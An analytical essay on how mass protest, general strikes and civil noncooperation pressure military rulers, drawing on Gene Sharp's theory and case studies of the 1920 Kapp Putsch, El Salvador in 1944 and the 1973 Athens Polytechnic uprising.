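# Mass protest and civil noncooperation against military rulers, and whether AI would remove their force

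## How unarmed civilians can put pressure on military rulers

Under military rule, officers hold the top offices or decide who does, and they rely on the armed forces to stay in power. Chile under General Augusto Pinochet is an example. Military rule usually begins with a coup d'état, in which the state's own armed forces seize control of it. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes 2017) cites a count of 94 countries, more than half of the world's total, where coups have overthrown the government at least once since the Second World War.

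Unarmed populations have sometimes driven military rulers from office. Besides protesting in the street, they have used noncooperation, which means withholding work, payment, obedience or service that a ruler needs. Civil resistance is organised unarmed struggle that combines protest with noncooperation. Zunes recounts that German banks refused to give money to the soldiers and right-wing civilians who seized Berlin in March 1920. In the Ruhr in 1923, Germans under French and Belgian occupation demonstrated at the courts that tried resisters and refused to mine coal.

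Defection occurs when soldiers, police, officials or allies stop obeying or supporting the ruler, whether by refusing orders, standing aside or changing sides. The South Korean army defected in 1960 by staying in its barracks, an example from *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018). The paper uses the word more narrowly, for an army's decision as an institution, and excludes soldiers who desert alone. The wider sense is useful because a ruler can lose his officials or his foreign patron while the army still obeys him.

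According to figures cited by Croissant and colleagues, nonviolent mass protest brought down only 7 percent of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down a third, though coups have become rarer since the 1980s and exits through protest more frequent. The two categories overlap, since mass protest can give insiders a reason to remove a ruler.

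### Sharp's dependence argument

The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the best-known explanation of how refusing to cooperate can hurt a ruler who holds all the weapons. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), a digest of his three-volume work of 1973, starts from the point, which he calls obvious and often forgotten, that nobody is born with the power to govern a country and no ruler can exercise it alone. A ruler must direct other people's behaviour, draw on money and materials, run a bureaucracy and punish the disobedient.

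Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, meaning the belief that the ruler has a right to rule; the number of people who obey and assist; their skills and knowledge; habits of obedience and shared beliefs; material resources, including revenue, transport and communications; and sanctions, his word for punishments. Other people supply all six, including the punishments, since a ruler who orders an arrest needs a policeman to make it and a jailer to hold the prisoner. The more closely a ruler wants to control a society, the more of this help he needs.

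When people stop supplying what a ruler needs, the ruler will try to force them to resume. Sharp's argument depends heavily on the limits of that force. In the Albert Einstein Institution's *Civilian Based Defense*, he points out that a jailed striker still does not work and that an executed mutineer will never carry out another order. Punishment restores cooperation only if it frightens those still free into going back to work, and punishing people itself takes labour. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, whom Sharp (1993) quotes in *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, thought totalitarian power was strong only as long as the state did not have to use it too often.

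Rule therefore fails if enough people stop cooperating, and keep refusing despite the punishments, because people no longer carry out orders. This is hard to achieve. Sharp insists that people must refuse collectively, which in practice means through unions, churches, professional bodies, local governments or similar organisations, because a ruler can deal with isolated people one at a time. An employer can likewise dismiss a handful of workers who walk out, but would find it much harder to dismiss a united union of many thousands.

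According to Sharp, how much a refusal hurts a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them and how much the ruler relies on them. Sharp lists these three factors side by side, but their effects must multiply more than add, because the number of people refusing matters very little if the ruler hardly relies on them.

### Rulers who need few of their subjects

The main objection to Sharp is that some rulers can still pay and command the men who protect them when millions of people refuse to cooperate. A junta that lives on oil exports needs the wells, the pipeline and the terminal, which a small workforce can run. It can do without shopkeepers' taxes and teachers' labour for a long time. A ruler with a foreign backer may get his money and ammunition from abroad. An army that recruits from one region or sect, houses its men apart from civilians and educates their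 children in its own schools may have few soldiers with relatives among the protesters. The recent claim that AI could do the work of clerks and policemen, and so end rulers' dependence on people, is the extreme form of this objection.

Sharp grants that a loyal section of the population can supply the police and soldiers who punish the rest, and that a foreign occupier draws most of its administrators and enforcers from outside the country, though he thinks the process applies there too. He responds to this problem most fully in *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, where he warns that bringing down a dictatorship will be "exceptionally difficult, or impossible" while police, bureaucrats and soldiers remain fully supportive and obedient. Refusal therefore has to spread to the groups the ruler depends on. These would be the engineers and tanker crews in an oil state, or the government that funds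 a client regime.

Sharp recommends that soldiers and officials disobey covertly rather than mutiny openly, since mutineers risk execution. Troops can fire over people's heads, police can fail to find wanted people, and civil servants can lose files or fall ill. A few people may be enough if their skills are rare, because losing specialist administrators and technicians weakens a ruler disproportionately.

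This reply is good, but it concedes a lot. It weakens the claim that rulers depend on the governed to the claim that every ruler depends on somebody, and whether ordinary people can reach that somebody will vary from country to country. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because after any failed uprising a defender can say that the refusal did not reach the people who mattered. The remedy is to use a ruler's payroll, revenue and chain of command to identify the groups he needed before looking at how the uprising ended.

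Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a sympathetic critique, also argues that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects is too simple. Workers differ in status, wages and ethnicity. Some owe the regime a favour, or have taken part in repressing a minority and fear what would happen if the regime fell. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone is both a superior and a subordinate. Technology matters too. A community that can feed itself can hold out for longer, and telephones help resisters more than television does because television carries messages in only one direction. Martin still thinks Sharp's theory is far more useful to activists than its academic rivals, and that it works best where there is an obvious oppressor, as there usually is under a junta.

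### Four channels of pressure

Protest and refusal to cooperate can put pressure on a military ruler by reducing output and revenue, stopping the administration from working, leading troops to refuse to shoot, or leading allies, rival officers or foreign backers to withdraw their support. Several of these often happen in the same week, and accounts written by the winners tend to credit the people as a whole, so it is important to specify what evidence would show that each one played a part.

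Most people think of a general strike as working through lost output. Such a strike stops work across many trades at once, here with a political demand, and may include employers and shopkeepers. Lost output puts pressure on a ruler slowly, and it often hurts the strikers sooner. In the Ruhr campaign of 1923, mine owners refused to serve the occupiers, railwaymen would not run trains for the French, and the German government financed the resistance. Severe hunger, unemployment and inflation followed, and Berlin called the campaign off on 26 September. Yet the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, admitted late that year that his policy had failed, and according to the Albert Einstein Institution volume, the occupiers achieved neither their economic nor their political aims. To show that lost revenue made a ruler give way, a historian would need evidence of falling tax receipts, idle ports or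 missed army pay, and some sign that the ruler or his business supporters acted because of these losses. If the ruler leaves within days, with money still in the treasury, even a total strike may have worked in some other way.

Civil-service refusal, where officials stay away from work or decline to carry out a ruler's orders, may do little economic damage, but it keeps the ruler's decisions from being carried out. Zunes's central finding about coups is that physical control of government buildings, generally the plotters' first target, is not the same as political control of the state. When nearly half a million Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, staff at the government news agency refused to issue a statement that Czechoslovak leaders had requested the invasion, and President Ludvík Svoboda refused to sign a document presented by a group of Stalinists. The Soviet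 Union held the country militarily but could not find enough collaborators for a puppet government. Installing a compliant leadership took eight months of political pressure, and even then, according to the Albert Einstein Institution account, it was Czechoslovak officials who gave way. The signs of this kind of refusal are unsigned decrees, unpaid salaries and ministers who cannot find deputies. It fails if soldiers or new recruits keep the offices running, however many officials have walked out.

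The third channel, disobedience within the army, opens only when the police can no longer contain a mostly peaceful movement and the ruler has to call in the army. Croissant and colleagues call this situation the "dictator's endgame" and found forty cases between 1946 and 2014. The army used large-scale force in nineteen of them, shifted its loyalty in fifteen and carried out a coup in six. Scattered disobedience is not enough to count. In Beijing in June 1989 there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit changed sides, and the army killed hundreds of people. Good evidence shows that a unit was ordered to fire and did not, and it can come from testimony, court-martial papers or the hurried replacement of troops. The absence of shooting is weaker evidence, since the ruler may never have given the order.

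A ruler may fall even when the army obeys his order to shoot. In twelve of the nineteen episodes of large-scale force the incumbent lost power, most often, according to Croissant and colleagues, because of pressure and shifting allegiances inside the regime. Polish troops and police crushed the shipyard workers in 1970, and the Politburo then pushed out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. Foreign patrons can also withdraw their support. As Sharp notes, the United States quickly abandoned Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 once the strength of the opposition was plain. This fourth channel is the hardest to document because the key conversations are private and the public explanations are unreliable. Erich Honecker of East Germany, for example, cited poor health when his colleagues forced him out in 1989. Useful evidence includes who delivered the ultimatum, when the aid stopped,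 and whether the people who moved against the ruler had wanted him gone before the protests began.

Street protest by itself withholds little that a ruler needs. Sharp, writing after the killings in Burma in 1988 and in Beijing in 1989, calls such actions largely symbolic and thinks that people who stay at home on strike may exert as much pressure at less risk. Protest matters mainly for its effect on soldiers and the ruler's allies, and bloodshed can strengthen that effect. Repression backfires when the support it loses the ruler outweighs the opposition it suppresses. Sharp calls this process political jiu-jitsu and expects it to work best when the victims have clearly stayed nonviolent, because observers then have no violence by protesters to weigh against the shooting. A massacre can therefore open the third and fourth channels within days, while a strike that began earlier is still draining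 the treasury. Telling the channels apart requires knowing the order of events and what the ruler still had (money, working ministries, obedient troops) on the day he left.

### How far a result goes

A ruler's departure is the most visible result of protest, but it can be the least important. A three-step outcome scale records whether the ruler left, whether the armed forces gave up government, and whether civilians still governed five years later. In Pakistan in 1969, mass protest preceded the fall of Field Marshal Ayub Khan, but another general, Yahya Khan, replaced him under martial law, so the case meets the first step but not the second.

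Such cases are common. Croissant and colleagues similarly record whether the leader left within a year, whether a transition to democracy followed within three, and whether the country was democratic after five. The leader left within a year in 31 of their forty episodes, and in 13 of those 31 no transition followed within three years. An army under pressure may give up its leader to keep control of the government. Sharp distrusts coups against dictators because they leave the distribution of power between population and army unchanged. The fourth channel looks especially likely to stop at the ruler's removal when it runs through rival officers, because the officers who remove him can then take his office.

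At the second step, an army that hands the ministries to civilians but still decides who fills them has not given up government. The third step tests for civilian rule, which is an easier standard to meet than the democracy score Croissant and colleagues use, because civilians can be autocrats too. Passing this test after five years does not prove that protest was the cause. Pakistan counts as democratic five years after 1969, but in the meantime its army had lost a war with India and, with it, half the country.

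Germany in 1920, El Salvador in 1944, Greece in 1973, Thailand in 1992, Sudan in 2019 and Myanmar since 2021 are useful to compare because they differ in how civilian pressure affected the rulers and in how much it achieved.

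## Germany 1920 and El Salvador 1944: rulers defeated mainly by refusal to work

In Germany in March 1920 and in El Salvador in May 1944, military rulers lost power within days of a general shutdown. Crowds also gathered in both countries, but the refusal to work did more to defeat the rulers. General Walther von Lüttwitz and his civilian partner, Wolfgang Kapp, had seized Berlin only hours before Germans began to stop work, and they never consolidated their control of the state. General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, by contrast, had governed El Salvador for more than twelve years.

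### Four days in Berlin

The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men, so the government had to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, which it had used against left-wing uprisings. Early in 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered one of the strongest, Hermann Ehrhardt's naval brigade, to disband. Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, demanded that the government withdraw the order. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, finds the government astonishingly weak at this point. President Friedrich Ebert and Noske urged Lüttwitz to resign but did not dismiss him when he refused.

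On the night of 12 March Lüttwitz sent the brigade, about 5,000 men, into Berlin. Noske asked his generals to stop it. All but one advised against fighting, according to *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, a memoir by a senior Chancellery official. General Hans von Seeckt's reason was that the German army does not shoot at the German army. Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. On the morning of Saturday 13 March the brigade occupied the government quarter, and Kapp, who ran an agricultural credit institution in East Prussia, proclaimed himself chancellor.

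As the ministers left, their press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike, with the Social Democratic ministers' names written at the bottom, and Brecht passed it to the newspapers. The main trade union federation and its white-collar counterpart backed the call that afternoon. The Communists refused at first but joined on the 14th. The Christian unions followed on the 15th and the civil servants' federation on the 16th, though Schneider notes that many of their members had already stopped work.

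The strike was concentrated in Berlin on Sunday and spread to the whole country on Monday, and 12 million people took part. Trains, trams and buses stopped, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, no newspapers appeared, and factories and public offices closed. Berlin also lost electricity, gas and water on Monday, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources.

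Kapp offered Carl Legien, the chairman of the union federation, a share in the government for the unions. After Legien refused, Kapp decreed that strike leaders and pickets would face summary execution, and Freikorps soldiers fired on marchers and groups of strikers in several places. The strikers stayed out, and Kapp gave up on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to hold on for another day as military dictator, until his own commanders deserted him. On the 18th, as the brigade marched out past the Brandenburg Gate, onlookers booed and the soldiers fired machine guns at them, killing 12 people and badly wounding 30.

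### What Kapp could not get done

Kapp needed officials to get his orders carried out beyond the government quarter. Brecht recounts that before the rebels reached the Chancellery that Saturday, he collected its metal stamps and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how bare the first decrees of the revolutionary government of 1918 had looked without an official stamp. A man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades then asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, put on the coat and left the building.

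Brecht published this story 46 years later and tells it partly as comedy. Kapp could presumably have ordered new stamps, but it would have been much harder to replace the officials who knew how to draft a decree and where to send it. Schneider confirms that officials of the national and Prussian governments refused to follow Kapp, except in the eastern provinces, where a sizeable number went over to him. Zunes reports that the leaders of the coup could not even find secretaries to type their memos. The leaders also had no newspapers to print their decrees and no trains to carry them, and in Berlin even military units could communicate only by courier.

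The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the rebel soldiers' wages. Refusal is unusually easy at a central bank because a few officials can hold up a payment from their desks by asking who authorised it. Armed men can empty a vault, but the cash will pay only the troops within reach. To pay garrisons across a country, a government needs tax receipts, accounts and clerks who accept one another's instructions. With the German railways and post stopped, even banknotes would have been hard to move.

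Still, this refusal lasted only four days, too short a time for soldiers to go hungry, and neither Schneider nor Brecht attributes any unit's change of mind to unpaid wages. Wavering officers more likely took the refusal as a sign that state institutions did not accept Kapp as chancellor.

Kapp could not get decisions made in Berlin carried out in the rest of Germany. In March 1920, only the ministry officials, the Reichsbank and the workers who ran the railways, telephones and power stations could have done that. Given a year, he might have found substitutes, since many senior officials had begun their careers under the Kaiser and did not much like the republic.

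### Other explanations for the German result

Brecht gives equal weight to three causes: the coup was weak, workers resisted it, and most top ministry officials stayed loyal to the legal government. He was one of those officials and may have been generous to his colleagues, but his emphasis on the plotters' weakness is fair, since they had a narrow following and disagreed about what they wanted.

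The army was also divided. Some officers refused to obey Kapp and Lüttwitz, but the army did nothing to stop the coup (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920*). The commands in several eastern provinces accepted the new rulers, while most others sympathised with them and waited. This division helped the strikers, because a united army could have put far more men into guarding power stations and driving trains. But the strike gave the waiting officers a way to judge who would win. It is hard to see why Lüttwitz's commanders would have abandoned him on the fifth day if the trains had been running and the ministries had been at work.

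Politicians who had stayed in Berlin also negotiated with Kapp's side from 15 March, offering new elections and an amnesty in exchange for resignations, although the ministers in Stuttgart had agreed that nobody should negotiate. The offer probably hastened the coup's end, but Kapp would have had little reason to consider it if he had been able to govern.

The unions' links to the legal government matter more, because few opponents of a junta have such links. The call to strike carried the names of sitting ministers, and the largest federation was close to the Social Democrats. Officials could refuse Kapp in the name of a constitution they had sworn to uphold and a president who was still giving orders. Brecht stresses that senior officials had no such choice under Franz von Papen and Adolf Hitler, because the constitutional president had appointed both men chancellor. The unions did not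 repeat the strike in 1933 either, and Schneider lists mass unemployment and the hardened split in the labour movement among the reasons.

Timing also helped defeat the German coup. Zunes argues that coup plotters are far more vulnerable to noncooperation in the first hours and days, before they control all the instruments of the state, but that their opponents usually have to improvise. The German plotters were still at that stage, and their opponents already had mass unions. The case is therefore strong evidence that a well-organised society can stop officers from consolidating a coup, but weak evidence about whether it can remove a junta that has spent years appointing its own officials.

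Germany passes all three steps of the outcome scale. Kapp and Lüttwitz left, the soldiers gave up the ministries, and civilians still governed in March 1925, although that spring voters elected Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, as president. The result for the army was less clear, because the new defence minister put Seeckt, who had refused to fight the rebels, in command, and much of Ehrhardt's brigade moved into the regular forces. In August 1920 parliament passed an amnesty that excluded only the coup's originators and leaders. A court convicted only one man, Kapp's interior minister Traugott von Jagow, and gave him the minimum sentence of five years, citing his "selfless love of the fatherland".

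The strikers who had stopped Kapp's government from functioning could not make the next government do what they wanted. The unions continued the strike after Kapp's fall, demanding a purge of the administration, the nationalisation of key industries and decisive influence over the formation of governments. They called it off when the government promised to take their demands into account, and work resumed on 23 March. The government broke most of its promises. Only Prussia carried out much of a purge, removing 88 district administrators and six higher-ranking officials who had been willing to follow Kapp. In the Ruhr, armed workers fought on and the army crushed them.

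### El Salvador: from armed revolt to shutdown

Martínez became president after a 1931 coup against the freely elected government of Arturo Araujo (Zunes 2010, *El Salvador*). He consolidated his rule with a massacre in January 1932. *Cycles of Contention* (Brockett 2009) puts the death toll at ten to thirty thousand. Martínez suppressed the unions, an obedient legislature extended his term, and he began his fourth term early in 1944.

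The historian Patricia Parkman gives the most detailed account of Martínez's fall in *Insurrectionary Civic Strikes in Latin America* (1990). According to Parkman, the air force and much of the army rose against him on 2 April 1944, and loyal troops defeated them by the 4th. Courts then sentenced dozens of people to death, most in their absence. Firing squads shot ten officers on 10 April, a civilian on the 11th and three more officers on the 24th. On the day of the last executions, university students declared a strike in protest, and at about the same time students and others began to organise a wider strike to make Martínez resign.

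The shutdown then spread through the capital. Students who worked in public agencies left their posts on 26 April, and secondary schools began to empty two days later. On 5 May physicians, lawyers, justices of the peace, pharmacists and dentists stopped work in San Salvador, all the banks and most of the shops closed, and staff walked out of many government offices. *The Ambassador in El Salvador (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*, an American embassy telegram that reached Washington early on 7 May, reports similar stoppages and adds engineers, nurses, the mayor's office and the British-owned railway. Strikes had also begun in Santa Ana and San Miguel. In these first days the cabinet met Martínez and reportedly advised him to resign.

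On 7 May police in San Salvador fired at a group of boys in the street and killed one. Angry crowds came out and the cabinet decided to resign. The next day a huge crowd gathered in front of the National Palace, the remaining government employees walked out, and buses and the second railway stopped. After a day of negotiations Martínez agreed to resign. He stepped down on 9 May, but the strikers did not return to work until he left the country on 11 May.

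### The civic strike

Latin Americans call this kind of shutdown a general strike, or a *huelga de brazos caídos* (strike of fallen arms). In *Nonviolent Insurrection in El Salvador*, Parkman prefers "civic strike", which she defines as a collective suspension of normal activities by people from diverse social groups who share a political objective. It differs from a labour strike in who takes part. In El Salvador, professionals and the press formed the core of the opposition, and labour supported them. Parkman notes that organised labour sided with the government during the attempted strike in Nicaragua a few weeks later.

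Salvadoran business owners also took part, paying their staff for the days they stayed at home and giving money to the movement. In an ordinary strike, lost wages may force workers to give in before the ruler does. If employers close their shops and keep paying, workers can stay out longer and need not fear dismissal. This works only if property owners also want the ruler gone. Martínez had turned part of the upper class against him, as every president who faced such a strike in these years had done.

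Soldiers can scatter a crowd with a single volley, but shooting is less useful against workers who stay home, because they are spread across thousands of houses and killing one of them does not reopen a bank. To get a bank clerk back to his desk, soldiers have to find him, bring him in and watch him, and he can still work badly. Soldiers may also find it easier to fire on a crowd they think is about to attack them than on a dentist in his own house. Martínez said after his fall that a movement of women and misguided youths "offered no target for a soldier". In San Pedro Sula, Honduras, in July 1944, the opposition failed to close the shops and factories but brought several hundred people into the street, and troops killed at least 22 of them.

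A determined government can force strikers back to work, however. In March 1935, Cubans held a civic strike against the domination of their country by the armed forces chief, Fulgencio Batista. It paralysed ten of the twelve government departments and stopped foreign trade and transport, and eight cabinet ministers resigned. The government arrested many opponents and murdered some of them. It dissolved the striking unions and threatened the death penalty for anyone who helped interrupt power, water or food supplies, while troops made some employees work at gunpoint. Strikers began to return within days. Parkman found no other government that repressed a civic strike so thoroughly, so staying at home may protect people mainly from rulers unwilling to go as far as Cuba's did.

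### Why Martínez gave way

Martínez could not get San Salvador back to work. Doctors, bank staff, shopkeepers and public employees had closed the city, and soldiers had neither the skills nor the numbers to replace them all. By 8 May he also needed new ministers. Parkman counts El Salvador among the countries where walkouts by civil servants crippled the government.

Martínez resigned, however, only three days after the banks closed, far too soon for lost revenue to have emptied the treasury. Parkman describes such cases using Sharp's distinction between "nonviolent coercion", in which the ruler has no effective choice left, and "accommodation", in which he still has one but gives way because he thinks the alternatives are worse. She suggests that accommodation explains the cases in which presidents resigned and most of those in which officers removed them. It fits Martínez well, since he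 refused when the army's chief of staff suggested that he order the troops to fire on the crowds. He also never tried to run the banks and offices with soldiers, so nobody knows whether he could have.

The cabinet's resignation is the best-documented influence on his decision. The ministers told him that they could not support the use of armed force against civilians. They had served him through the executions of April, but the strike and the shooting led them to leave, so the loss of these allies was not a separate cause.

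Their objection also raises the question of why Martínez, who was responsible for a massacre in 1932, held back in 1944. Many of those killed in 1932 were peasants, while the strikers of 1944 included the capital's doctors, lawyers and bankers. The April executions had caused widespread revulsion, and during the strike the government tried to placate its opponents. Martínez's own explanation, that soldiers had no proper target, is flattering and cannot be complete, because a very large crowd gathered outside the National Palace on 8 May.

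He may have doubted that his men would shoot. A large part of the army had rebelled only a month earlier, and police who caught strike organisers were letting them go. Time's *Theosophist's End*, a news report from that month, claimed that his army had deserted him, but this is hard to reconcile with his chief of staff's proposal to open fire. Parkman says only that doubts about the army's reliability may have influenced him. Without a record of any unit refusing an order, nobody can say how much those doubts affected his decision.

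American pressure seems to have mattered less. In July 1943 the State Department opposed a sale of machine guns to El Salvador, according to the Office of the Historian's *Opposition by the Department of State to requested sale of machine guns*, but that was ten months before the strike and does not explain why Martínez fell when he did. The Salvadoran opposition quoted Allied wartime propaganda about democracy and reproached Thurston because Washington did not act on it. Parkman treats the United States as a decisive actor in only two of the eleven cases in which a president left office after a civic strike between 1931 and 1961: Cuba in 1933 and the Dominican Republic in 1961.

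### The army stays in power

El Salvador passes only the first step of the outcome scale. The presidency went to another officer, General Andrés Menéndez, who promised constitutional reform and elections. Salvadorans had five months of free speech and a free press under him, and restored the 1886 constitution. In October 1944 Colonel Osmín Aguirre y Salinas and other officers removed Menéndez. According to Time's *El Salvador Dangling Arms*, Aguirre suspended the constitution and Salvadorans began a second *brazos caídos* against him.

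It did not dislodge him. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *El Salvadorans bring down dictator 1944* attributes the loss to the lack of a strategy for defending the gain by nonviolent means. Parkman's comparison suggests a deeper difficulty. Civic strikes could unite landowners, bankers, students and some workers because they asked for little more than the president's removal. That demand left the armed forces alone, and their commanders could keep or even increase their power by standing aside. In Cuba in 1935, strikers demanded an end to military rule itself, and the commanders fought for their own position and won. The Salvadoran strikers' demand was easier to win, but it left the army as strong as before, and officers still governed El Salvador in May 1949, five years after Martínez left.

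## Greece 1973: a crushed student uprising that brought down one dictator but not the junta

Unlike Martínez, who resigned after declining to have his troops fire on a crowd, Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos, the military ruler of Greece, used force against protesters. He sent tanks against students at the Athens Polytechnic in the early hours of 17 November 1973, and his soldiers obeyed. Eight days later other officers overthrew him and set up a harsher dictatorship, which lasted until July 1974.

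### A controlled liberalisation

Papadopoulos had seized power on 21 April 1967 with a group of far-right, middle-ranking officers, mostly colonels, who surprised their superiors (Kouki 2021, *Rupture or Continuity?*). The junta had no party behind it, and its officers belonged to rival factions. Tzortzis (2022) explains in *“Corrective Intervention” versus “Unfinished Revolution”* that Papadopoulos wanted to turn the dictatorship into a lasting system under his own control. Hardliners in the junta wanted to stay in power indefinitely for the pay, fast promotions and government posts.

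Papadopoulos relied on Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of the military police, to keep his rivals in check. Ioannidis never took a government post and instead built support within the officer corps. In a September 1972 memorandum, the CIA warned that the threat of a successful coup would grow rapidly if Ioannidis turned against Papadopoulos.

By then the economy was also slowing and European governments were pressing for democracy. Early in 1973 law students protested in Athens, joined by some workers and clerks, and in May the authorities uncovered a plot by naval officers to blockade the city. On 1 June Papadopoulos announced that Greece would become a republic and hold elections by the end of 1974. Tzortzis's earlier article in Greek, *Η Μεταπολίτευση που δεν έγινε* (roughly "The transition that did not happen", 2007), lists the concessions: Papadopoulos released the last 300 or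 so political prisoners under a general amnesty, lifted martial law across the country and eased censorship. A referendum in July gave him an official 78.4 percent, and in August he became president.

Under the new constitution, Papadopoulos kept control of defence, internal security and public order as president, and a British diplomat noted that he could bring back martial law whenever he liked. Only one politician of any standing, Spyros Markezinis, would serve under these terms. Markezinis had been a successful economics minister in the 1950s, but his party had never won more than 3 percent of the vote when it stood alone. He took office as prime minister on 8 October, leading the first all-civilian cabinet since the coup, and planned to announce on 17 November that free elections would take place the following February.

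The concessions gave students room to organise. Athens had fewer police on its streets, and student committees could negotiate with the education minister. Leonidas Kyrkos, a politician of the non-communist left, later said that the uprising could never have happened without this relaxation. The government also had reason to hesitate to use force, because a violent crackdown would discredit the elections it was about to call. It then provoked a dispute with the students by insisting that they hold their union elections only after the national ones. Tzortzis counts this among its worst mistakes, though the Polytechnic's deputy dean remembered the students as having only one real demand, that Papadopoulos should go.

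### The occupation of the Polytechnic

Students occupied the Polytechnic, a technical university in central Athens, on 14 November. Students who belonged to no party went ahead without waiting for the party youth organisations, and the main communist groups opposed the occupation before joining it on the 15th. The occupiers called on Athenians to support them over a radio station they ran from the campus.

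Workers came too and held their own assembly inside the grounds. An anonymous participant complains in The Anarchist Library's *Two translations concerning the Athens Polytechnic uprising of 1973* that the assembly learned only afterwards, from newspapers, that it had supposedly had two representatives on the coordinating committee, among dozens of students. The account is partisan, but if it is right, the students leading the occupation had little connection with the workers inside the grounds, and even less with the factories.

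By the evening of Friday 16 November, crowds filled the streets around the campus. The Athens newspaper To Vima has reconstructed that night from press reports of the time, which drew on junta-controlled sources. Police used tear gas to drive people out of the main squares by about nine o'clock, but demonstrators regrouped and blocked the roads with buses and trolleys. Some attacked the Ministry of Public Order. At eleven, according to a chronology in the Marxists Internet Archive, the students were using their radio station and loudspeakers to ask people not to leave. Papadopoulos, who as president had sole authority over the troops, sent in the army. A government source said the police had urgently asked for help.

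About twenty tanks surrounded the Polytechnic. Students clung to the railings under the searchlights, sang the national anthem and shouted to the soldiers that they were brothers. At three in the morning a tank broke down the main gate, and police and commandos went in behind it and cleared the campus by half past three.

The students' appeals had not stopped the soldiers. The British ambassador thought the Athens garrison was badly led, badly trained and unsuited to riot control, and that it had fired indiscriminately, but these faults reflected a lack of skill rather than disobedience. Papadopoulos restored martial law. Markezinis went to the Defence Ministry and congratulated the armed forces on ending the uprising "successfully and bloodlessly", which destroyed what credibility he had as an independent prime minister.

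### How many people died

On the morning of 17 November the newspaper Ta Nea reported four dead and about 130 injured. A news report from the following week, reproduced in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*, put the dead at 13. According to Proto Thema, on the night the junta fell in 1974, Athenians carried candles to the Polytechnic to mourn the dead, without knowing how many there were.

The standard death toll is now 24, based on a list of identified victims drawn up by the National Hellenic Research Foundation. To Vima calls the list provisional because the research continues. Some tallies add 16 unidentified victims to make 40, but unidentified deaths are much harder to verify. The official inquiry after the junta's fall found that nobody had died inside the campus. Diomidis Komninos, the first person killed by a bullet, was outside the Polytechnic helping to carry the wounded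 when guards from the Ministry of Public Order shot him. Spyridon Kontomaris, a former member of parliament, had already died of a heart attack after breathing tear gas on Stadiou Street.

Lialiouti, a historian at the University of Athens, and Voglis, in a review of work on the student movement, both note that the far right in Greece denies that the crackdown killed any civilians. The inquiry's finding about the campus does not support this claim. Researchers have identified 24 deaths, and the serious dispute is over how many more they have yet to identify.

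### Ioannidis's coup

On the morning of 25 November, tanks appeared in Athens again and met little or no resistance. In a note, a "Revolutionary Committee" informed Papadopoulos that he, his vice-president and the Markezinis government had resigned at the demand of the armed forces. Another general became president, but Ioannidis held the real power.

One plausible reading is that the uprising caused Papadopoulos's overthrow by discrediting his liberalisation. Lialiouti calls it a catalyst that brought existing tensions into the open and hastened the overthrow. According to Tzortzis, the size of the demonstrations and some of the slogans convinced many officers, who remembered the civil war of 1946–49, that communist subversion was returning. The killings persuaded civilians that the promised elections were a cover for one-man rule. Within three days, Papadopoulos had lost credibility with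 both these officers and the public.

The other reading is that the uprising was a pretext for the coup, as New Greek TV's *The Athens Polytechnic Uprising* puts it. The best support comes from Tzortzis, who maintains that the plotters chose a date of roughly 25 to 30 November long before the occupation and did not change it. His 2022 article repeats the claim without giving a source. If the claim comes from the plotters' own recollections, it needs some caution, because they had good reason to present the coup as a considered act rather than a panicked response to students.

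Other evidence shows that the men who removed Papadopoulos were conspiring against him before students entered the Polytechnic in November. In late August Ioannidis visited General Grigorios Bonanos, a senior commander, and spoke of Papadopoulos with such contempt that Bonanos realised Ioannidis was preparing something. That summer Papadopoulos tried to move Ioannidis to a harmless post on the presidential staff and then to a remote division in the north-west, but Ioannidis refused both. He took a month's leave in mid-October and, according to Tzortzis, came back with the coup planned. Officers had been complaining for months about corruption and the betrayal of the "revolution" of 1967. When Ioannis Ladas, a hardliner, handed over the interior ministry in October, he asked who had ended the revolution, and why.

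The uprising still changed the circumstances of the coup. It forced Markezinis to postpone the press conference at which he was to announce elections from 17 November to Monday the 26th. Ioannidis struck the day before. He may have fixed that date weeks earlier, or he may have chosen it to act before the announcement, in which case the students did affect the timing. Without the uprising, he would have had to overthrow a government that had already promised Greeks a vote on a named day. Martial law may also have helped Ioannidis. Papadopoulos thought it protected him because it put every unit on alert, but plotters commanded some of those units.

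In 1993 Markezinis blamed his fall on the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, rather than on the Polytechnic uprising. He said Kissinger had brought him down for refusing to let American forces use bases in Crete during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. A deposed prime minister has obvious reasons to prefer this version, and it does not explain the conspiracy that Bonanos had noticed in August.

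The historical evidence is thinner than the event's fame suggests. Kouki observes that the dictatorship never became a subject of systematic historical research in Greece, and much of the evidence about the plot comes from memoirs by officers and politicians with reputations to defend. *Children of the Dictatorship*, Kostis Kornetis's main history of the student movement, treats student activism as a major source of pressure on the colonels and the uprising as its high point. This is compatible with either reading, since a regime can be under pressure from students and still lose its leader to a plot that began elsewhere. The uprising probably made an intended coup easier, and perhaps determined its exact day. It is much less likely that Papadopoulos would have fallen that month without Ioannidis, because the troops had obeyed Papadopoulos and retaken the campus in half an hour.

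### Eight more months of military rule

Many Greeks at first welcomed the change, assuming that the new rulers would permit a real transition, but Ioannidis did not intend to. In December he told Stylianos Pattakos, one of the leaders of the 1967 coup, that they would exile their opponents to the islands and stay in power for thirty years. Kornetis, quoted by Tzortzis, finds no recorded open action against the regime during the eight months that followed.

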